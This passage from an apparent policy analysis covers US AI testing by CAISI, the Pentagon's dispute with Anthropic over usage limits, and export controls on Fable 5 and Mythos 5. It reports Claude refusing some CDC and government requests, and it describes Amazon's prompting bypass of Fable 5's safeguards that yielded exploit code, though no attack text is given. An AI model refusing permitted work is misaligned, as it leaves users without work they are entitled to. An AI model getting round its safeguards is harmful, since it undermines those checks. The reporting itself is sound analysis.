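In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out Trump's new executive order. They also told it to take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources for both instructions. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

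OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found less or its findings stayed confidential.

### Why companies take part

Companies get help that they would struggle to buy. Anthropic credits government testers with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling, and says that specialist teams find subtle flaws that public bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) may miss. Anthropic has reason to flatter a government partner, but the ChatGPT Agent case supports its claim, because the attack required knowledge of both ordinary hacking and AI agents.

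Lutnick also made the center the industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI, which should have spared companies from dealing separately with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NSA. But by the summer of 2026, Axios described companies negotiating with many agencies that were sometimes at odds with each other.

Testing agreements also offer firms influence. OpenAI says that working together gives governments the experience to develop "technically-grounded best practices". A company that has spent two years showing officials how it tests its models can expect later standards to resemble its own methods. Lutnick also told the center to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Oduro (2025), in *Shaping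 AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that the center's role as the industry's contact departed from the old institute's mission of working with academics and civil society as well. This is a form of the worry about regulatory capture, and it is harder to answer because the test results are confidential.

Companies also cooperate to avoid stricter oversight. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the first agreements came during a push for regulation that included a controversial California bill. In 2026 the likely alternative was control by security agencies, which might be quicker to call a model dangerous and delay it. OpenAI and other companies talked to administration officials about preserving the center's power, Hindustan Times reported. OpenAI also publicly asked for the center to have more resources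 and responsibilities. Companies rarely lobby for a bigger inspectorate, so this request is good evidence that OpenAI values the center's help and does not expect the center to cause it much trouble.

### Testing without the power to block

The center cannot block a model's release or order a company to fix it. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The center seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both in June 2026, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision.

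There is a good argument for leaving the center without the power to block a release. A company would hesitate to give an unprotected model to officials who could use the results to keep it off the market. Blocking power would increase what a company loses from a bad result, C, and some companies would respond by offering less access.

A company has less incentive to fix a flaw when the repair is expensive. Suppose a flaw has a one in four chance of being exploited, which would cost the company $20 million. The company should be willing to spend up to $5 million on a repair. A day of engineers' time costs much less than that, but a month's delay to a major release probably costs much more, even if the harm to the public would justify the delay. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes postponing a release because of the center's findings, so their accounts don't show whether a company would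 accept such a delay.

The center and the bureau that administers export controls both belong to the Commerce Department and answer to the same secretary. This weakens the argument for a tester without regulatory power, which also assumes that companies can keep the tester separate from officials who have that power. The center's lack of authority therefore protects companies less than it would if the center were outside Commerce.

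Companies can also end voluntary access, even when the tester is capable. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the two companies would not let Britain's institute test new models, although it has more money and a longer public record of finding flaws than the Center.

Private evaluators may take over some of the center's work. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that offer them access to source code, training data and partly trained models, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That access goes well beyond what NIST has described for the center. OpenAI tied the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. Companies that signed the accord have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by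 December 31, 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report based on Reuters.

In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role this leaves for government testing. The clearest answer is classified work, because private evaluators generally lack access to the government's secrets. Independence is a weaker answer, because under a voluntary agreement AI companies can limit the center's access or drop it, just as they can with private evaluators.

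### The budget

In fiscal 2026 the center had about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest was one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so unless Congress or another fund replaces it, the center's budget will return to $10 million.

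The Institute for Progress estimated that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan, Axios reported. That is more than five times what it had. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* makes a larger proposal, which adds secure computing facilities. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had attacked Biden's reporting duty, sponsored a bill to write the center into law and said it would eventually need close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

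| Budget or estimate | Per year |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million |
| Appropriation plus loan | about $15 million |
| Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363 | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, limited center | $26 million |
| Institute for Progress, full AI Action Plan | $84 million |
| Federation of American Scientists, enlarged center | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
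| Obernolte's own estimate | close to $100 million |

The estimates vary because they describe different versions of the center. They come from people who want it to be larger, but even the lowest is well above the current budget. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also told the House science committee in July 2026 that the center could use more resources, since the people it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

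### Directors, names and the White House

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, and Hindustan Times reports that some officials had the same impression. The administration could reasonably worry about having a company's recent employee run tests of that company and its competitors. But the center needs people who have built frontier models, and few of them have worked outside these companies. If a past job at a company that has fallen out with the White House disqualifies someone, other companies will wonder whether the same hostility could affect how officials treat their test results.

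Chris Fall, who had held senior science posts at the Energy Department, took over but resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a department official, everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was interim, although NIST's May announcement had simply called Fall the director. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by November.

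The center's name changes are a less reliable sign of trouble. When its name lost the word "safety" in 2025, its mission also shifted toward national security and American competitiveness. But the later change to CAISSI followed a September 2026 order requiring all agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the new name alone is weak evidence about the center's independence. The Pentagon renamed its AI office under the same policy and said that existing programs would continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

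Who directs the center's staff matters more. In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed the report, says Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. The request that the center's staff report informally to the White House became public on November 8 through two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press to protect current staff.

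Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Companies also have reason to fear that officials will use a finding against a firm they already dislike. Outsiders cannot check for either problem without published reports.

The administration describes the arrangement as coordination. In June, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that many agencies were working closely together on the president's AI agenda, and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. In October, a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown why the center's leaders should be closer to the people making AI decisions. This argument has some merit, because the center's test results had little effect in June and, as some supporters of the change argue, an office near the president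 might have more influence and attract more money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the center. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

Cairncross left the administration later in November, according to Al-Ahed News' *Pentagon Official Kirsten Davies Named New US National Cyber Director*, which drew on Axios reporting. Cairncross's successor, Kirsten Davies, had been the Pentagon's chief information officer.

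## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

While government testers were examining Anthropic's models under a voluntary agreement, the Pentagon was using them for military work. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the military could do with the models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon based its case partly on Anthropic's own statements about the limits of its products.

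### From contract to ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 they got a version for national security work called Claude Gov. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

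In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

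Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. In January he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also objected on principle, arguing that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

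Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (the administration calls his department the Department of War) had ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

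Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then banned companies that do business with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized that ban.

### A question about an operation

One of the Pentagon's complaints concerned a sensitive military operation overseas. Media reports that Anthropic put into the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

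Michael wrote in a March 2 memorandum that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations, although their contract with the Pentagon's main contractor clearly permitted it. He later said he was referring to one Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor that supports the Pentagon's operations. Lin found nothing to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Before the designations, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

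The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes the episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in the operation, and says this dispute left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. That description is much stronger than one of a question put to a contractor, and it fits poorly with Michael's own view that the contract clearly allowed the use.

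Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. By his account, its leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its terms of use, and Amodei said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. But if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, he had good reason to worry, because a commander can't wait for a company to respond.

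### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth signed both formal designations on March 3. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who may use it | secretary of defense | head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
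| Conduct | sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise to "subvert" | sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or otherwise to "manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier | not required in advance | required in advance, except in urgent cases |
| Less intrusive measures | must not be reasonably available | must not be reasonably available |
| Ruling | unlawful, August 27, 2026 | upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

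Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to put malware on classified military networks, as Lawfare explains. Lin ruled that the law covers hidden, hostile acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had mainly feared that Anthropic might switch off or change Claude during an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government's lawyers dropped that claim, arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

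Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had written in a four-page memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin set the designation aside but left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

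The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. In their view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating how the product works, whatever Anthropic's motives. RedState quotes Katsas as calling such manipulation a "certainty", while accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions". The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked tasks for government users more than once. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, and that a "critical defense system" might therefore "fail to engage".

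The Pentagon had not given Anthropic the advance notice that the 2018 law requires, but the majority treated this as harmless, according to Mondaq. Anthropic responded afterward, and its answers did not change Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that Congress had been thinking of threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in an ABC News story republished by Formosa Deportiva). She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

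The statutes' different wording can explain why the courts blocked only one of the two designations, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The majority found no causal connection between the criticism and the exclusion, which it attributed to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin and the majority considered essentially the same events and records. They probably disagreed in part because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, which contain most of the hostile language.

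On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

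### The case for a supplier without a veto

The Pentagon has a good argument that it can't depend on a supplier who may object during an operation. Commanders have to know what a system will do before they rely on it, and a refusal during a missile attack could cost lives. Elected leaders and Congress, not a company, are supposed to decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Thayer (2026) made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

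Testing removes only some of that uncertainty. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque to check like a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If a model wrongly refused one request in 10,000, testers would have to try about 30,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one wrongful refusal. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, but those tests could easily miss a rare refusal.

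But this argument applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the difference was that the Pentagon didn't trust Anthropic. A supplier that states its limits also makes testing easier. Suppose a model refuses one request in 10,000, and testers know that all the refusals fall within a category that makes up 1 percent of requests. Within that category, the model refuses one request in 100, so about 300 tests give the same 95 percent chance of seeing at least one refusal.

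The Pentagon could also have ended its contract and switched to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The Pentagon's lawyers replied that this would leave Claude in other contractors' products. This is a real problem with that option, but Lin noted that Michael did not mention it in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules appear to cover subcontractors.

### When a stated limit becomes evidence

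Anthropic argues that a supplier punished for stating limits will stop stating them. It estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would equal 20 years of income at that rate. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, calling the risk of financial harm to one company "relatively contained".

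A supplier can't hide a contract term, because a limit that the customer has never seen doesn't bind the customer. A company that wants to avoid what happened to Anthropic will therefore drop its limits or decline to sell to the Pentagon. If it drops them, the Pentagon gets a simpler contract but may lose a useful warning. A developer that thinks its model is too unreliable to control a weapon now has a reason to sign for "all lawful uses" without disclosing its doubts.

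In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model itself refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem and told the Pentagon during the contract talks that it was almost resolved. The government's lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly as a reason for distrust. A supplier loses little by disclosing common refusals, because customers notice them anyway, but it has more to lose by disclosing a rare one that nobody has found.

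Questions about a particular operation are the easiest to suppress. The executive made the remark to another company, Anthropic took no further action, and Amodei told the Pentagon there was no objection, but the remark still appeared in the memorandum that justified the designation. A cautious company would tell its staff never to ask such a question, even if they had noticed Claude doing a task it does badly.

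Concealment is also risky, because a hidden restriction looks much more like sabotage than an open one. The government told Lin that it feared Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter" a model's behavior, but it also argued that such changes are very hard to detect. In the earlier inequality, D is therefore high and d is low. Suppose a supplier loses twice as much when the Pentagon discovers a hidden restriction as when the Pentagon punishes it for an open one. If the chance of punishment for openness is 40 percent, hiding the restriction has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of discovery is below 20 percent.

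The majority's reasoning leaves room for some candor. If Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term, a supplier that accepts the Pentagon's terms should be free to criticize the department's policies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, casts doubt on how far this protection goes. According to the analysis, the majority also gave weight to Anthropic's concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy, as if disagreement were itself a security risk. Even on a generous reading, the ruling protects opinions about policy better than it protects information about the product, which officials need most.

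### Have suppliers gone quiet?

Some of the evidence for a chilling effect consists of predictions by Anthropic's supporters. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage debate among the people who best understand the technology. The government did not dispute that its actions could deter an ordinary speaker. Lin thought officials wanted to deter others by making a public example of Anthropic. The intended audience was presumably other AI companies and defense contractors.

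In November 2026, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advised contractors to leave conversations with the government about Anthropic's products, as far as possible, to employees who fully understand the legal developments. This is sensible advice for a client, but it could easily exclude the engineers who know how a model fails.

Other AI companies were also cautious about taking sides. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities, but neither company joined them. The companies' absence is weak evidence of fear, because both compete with Anthropic and OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

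Anthropic kept talking to the government. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before offering its Mythos model outside the company in April, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei discussed collaboration with White House officials on April 17. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. The company also renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI that spring. After the D.C. Circuit's April order, Anthropic said it remained focused on "working productively with the government", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

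This shows that a designation by one department need not end a company's cooperation with the others, or even with every part of that department. It is weaker evidence of what another company would do. Lin had suspended most of the measures on March 26, twelve days before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the government badly wanted Mythos for its cyber defenses. Anthropic had also built its reputation on speaking openly about AI's dangers. A smaller supplier with a replaceable product would have much less protection. Lin cited no supplier that had withheld a specific warning, but a company that had would be unlikely to tell a court.

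### A contract against unannounced changes

In June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It calls for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or altering AI systems without notice, the danger Michael had described in March. Such a clause would add little for Claude Gov, because Anthropic can't alter a deployed model and the Pentagon decides when to install a new one. It would matter more for a model that a supplier runs on its own servers and can change at any time.

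The memorandum also bears on whether the Pentagon needed to designate Anthropic. Both statutes require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and a contract clause is much less intrusive than exclusion. Lin found no sign that Hegseth had considered any alternative, but the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's finding. A clause about unannounced changes could have addressed the fear of secret interference, though it would not have settled the argument over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

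A contract clause requiring suppliers to announce changes to their products would give them a better reason to be candid than the designation did. A supplier that announces a change has kept its promise, and the Pentagon can test the new version before relying on it. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, however, the announcement could also be used as proof that the supplier manipulates its product. Limiting how the Pentagon may use the announcement would reduce that danger. For example, the contract could let the Pentagon reject the new version or end the contract, but not cite the announcement as grounds for a designation.

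## The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export controls followed a warning from another company, whereas the Pentagon had penalized Anthropic over limits that Anthropic itself had stated. In June 2026 Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The next day the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days.

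### Before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work, and added heavy safeguards to Fable 5, the public version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's testing institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The Commerce Department's review and testing raised no significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story.

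People close to Anthropic say the government accepted the release, but their accounts differ. The account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) is that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object. The account in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report, is that the company received approval. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week before the launch, gave officials no formal role in approving a model. Without such a role, a company may take an official's lack of objection as permission when the official did not intend it that way.

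Officials already distrusted Anthropic over Mythos, which it had offered to selected partners since April. According to *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organizations that would get access, and officials had agreed to it. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, and officials say it took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off that company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denies that it withheld the company's name. At that point, before Amazon had found anything, officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted to impose export controls, but others in the administration thought this too drastic.

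### Amazon's warning

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 soon after its release on June 9 and found a prompting method that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

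Politico's source, as relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, said instead that the warning originated in a request from the administration for Amazon's feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios, which did not name them.

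It is unclear how thoroughly the government checked the warning before acting on it. A White House official told Politico that the administration had reviewed Amazon's findings with the NSA, which thought there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. But people familiar with the matter told the New York Times that NSA officials took no part in the June 12 decision. Both accounts could be true if the NSA gave a technical opinion and others chose the response. CAISI does not appear in the published accounts of the decision, although it is part of the Commerce Department. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that several officials thought Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

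### The afternoon of June 12

Officials first tried to reach Amodei around noon Eastern time, according to a person close to the company. At 1:15 p.m. they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they did not define. Amodei joined three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and argued that they had misunderstood the problem. Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

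Lutnick's letter imposing the controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about almost everything else. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also include long accounts from both sides, mostly from unnamed people.

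| | Administration officials | Anthropic's side | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives responded within 15 minutes | Fox Business |
| The request | They begged the company "for hours" to work with them | They announced a 90-minute deadline and never asked for cooperation | Hindustan Times |
| The response | Anthropic brushed off their concerns | It never refused to fix anything and had no details to work from | Fox Business |
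| Technical experts | They asked for experts on Friday morning, and none came until Sunday night | Senior technical staff met officials online all weekend | The Spokesman-Review |
| Earlier threats | They had threatened controls weeks before | The first threat came on June 12 | Axios, The Spokesman-Review |

The timing is consistent with both accounts of the request. A deadline set at 1:15 passed at 2:45, and the letter came more than two and a half hours later. Officials may well have spent those hours trying to change Amodei's mind while Anthropic thought the ultimatum it was arguing against had already expired.

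The alleged refusal is harder to judge. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he refused. Amodei clearly refused to withdraw it, since he spent the afternoon arguing that the finding was minor. But he may still have been willing to fix it, and officials have described their request sometimes as a fix and sometimes as a withdrawal.

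Anthropic complained about missing details, but if Amazon had told it about the flaw before Jassy told the government, it already knew the substance of the warning. It still lacked confirmation that this was the threat officials meant. That evening, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order, and that the government had given it only "verbal evidence".

Reuters, which saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, reported that he cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. The law calls for this finding, but he gave no facts to support it and did not describe the bypass.

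### How an export rule shut down a product at home

The Commerce Department used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the department immediately require one company to get a license for a particular product, without first publishing a rule. Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for a license before any export of the models, "including deemed export", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

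A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a license to let an Indian student in Boston, or one of its own foreign engineers, use Fable 5.

A manufacturer under export controls can stop its foreign shipments and keep selling at home, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off everyone. If 100 million of its users were foreign nationals, even a check that caught 99.9 percent of them would let 100,000 through, and each could be a violation.

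The administration seems to have wanted the models taken offline. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick back after reading the letter and said he realized the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official's account is right, Commerce used the deemed-export rule to recall a product from the American market, which the new executive order had not given anyone the power to do.

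Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The legal authorities it relied on were not designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. An earlier Biden administration rule restricted exports of some models' weights, which a foreign company could use to run the model itself, whereas people who type questions into Fable 5 never receive its weights.

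On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and whether models from other developers had the same ability. They also asked whether officials had told Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem. A company deciding whether to share information with the government would want answers to the same questions.

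### How serious was the bypass?

On June 12 Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It published its evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on the day the controls ended. Several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an exploit.

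More than 80 security executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, urged the administration to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. She got the report from Anthropic, which presumably expected her to be sympathetic. But the officials who called the report misleading had no obvious reason to help Anthropic.

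Other officials thought the bypass had unlocked dangerous abilities, though they disagreed about how much it had unlocked. Sources told Axios that Amazon had accessed portions of Mythos, while Fox Business described a workaround that unlocked all of Mythos's cyber abilities. Such a workaround would be a universal jailbreak, but neither Anthropic nor Moussouris described anything close to that in Amazon's report.

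A better argument for the officials' position is that a gap in a weak model's safeguards gives an attacker little, while the same gap in a much stronger model could give a great deal to someone who pushed further than Amazon's researchers had. One official said other models did not worry the government because none had reached Mythos' level. Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could match the output in the report, but not what else the technique might have produced. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and officials have offered no public evidence that it did.

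Anthropic's first statement was also incomplete, because it mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code. A later guide to Fable 5's safeguards lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Anthropic means to block. Amazon therefore seems to have got past a safeguard that mattered to Anthropic, even if a cheap model would have provided the same result.

### How Anthropic got the models back

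Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on June 15, but the talks had stalled by the next day. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no company knows how to build. One White House official gave the Washington Post conditions that were easier to meet: Anthropic had to account for everyone who had received Mythos and strengthen Fable 5's protections.

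To meet the second condition, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. The US official who spoke to Axios said the company thought it had solved the problem and was only fine-tuning. But CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, and Anthropic had to do more. The heads of several agencies then approved the result one after another.

In a June 26 letter, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the controls until he withdrew them on June 30, and users got it back on July 1.

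Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the fix satisfied the government but took little capability away from attackers.

CAISI's opinion is public only through the two sides' accounts. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is compatible with the official's account, since safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one technique. But if CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, its view gives little support to the decision to pull the model. CAISI had by then received orders to stop publishing its assessments,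 so outsiders can't check either account against one.

### A scale for jailbreaks

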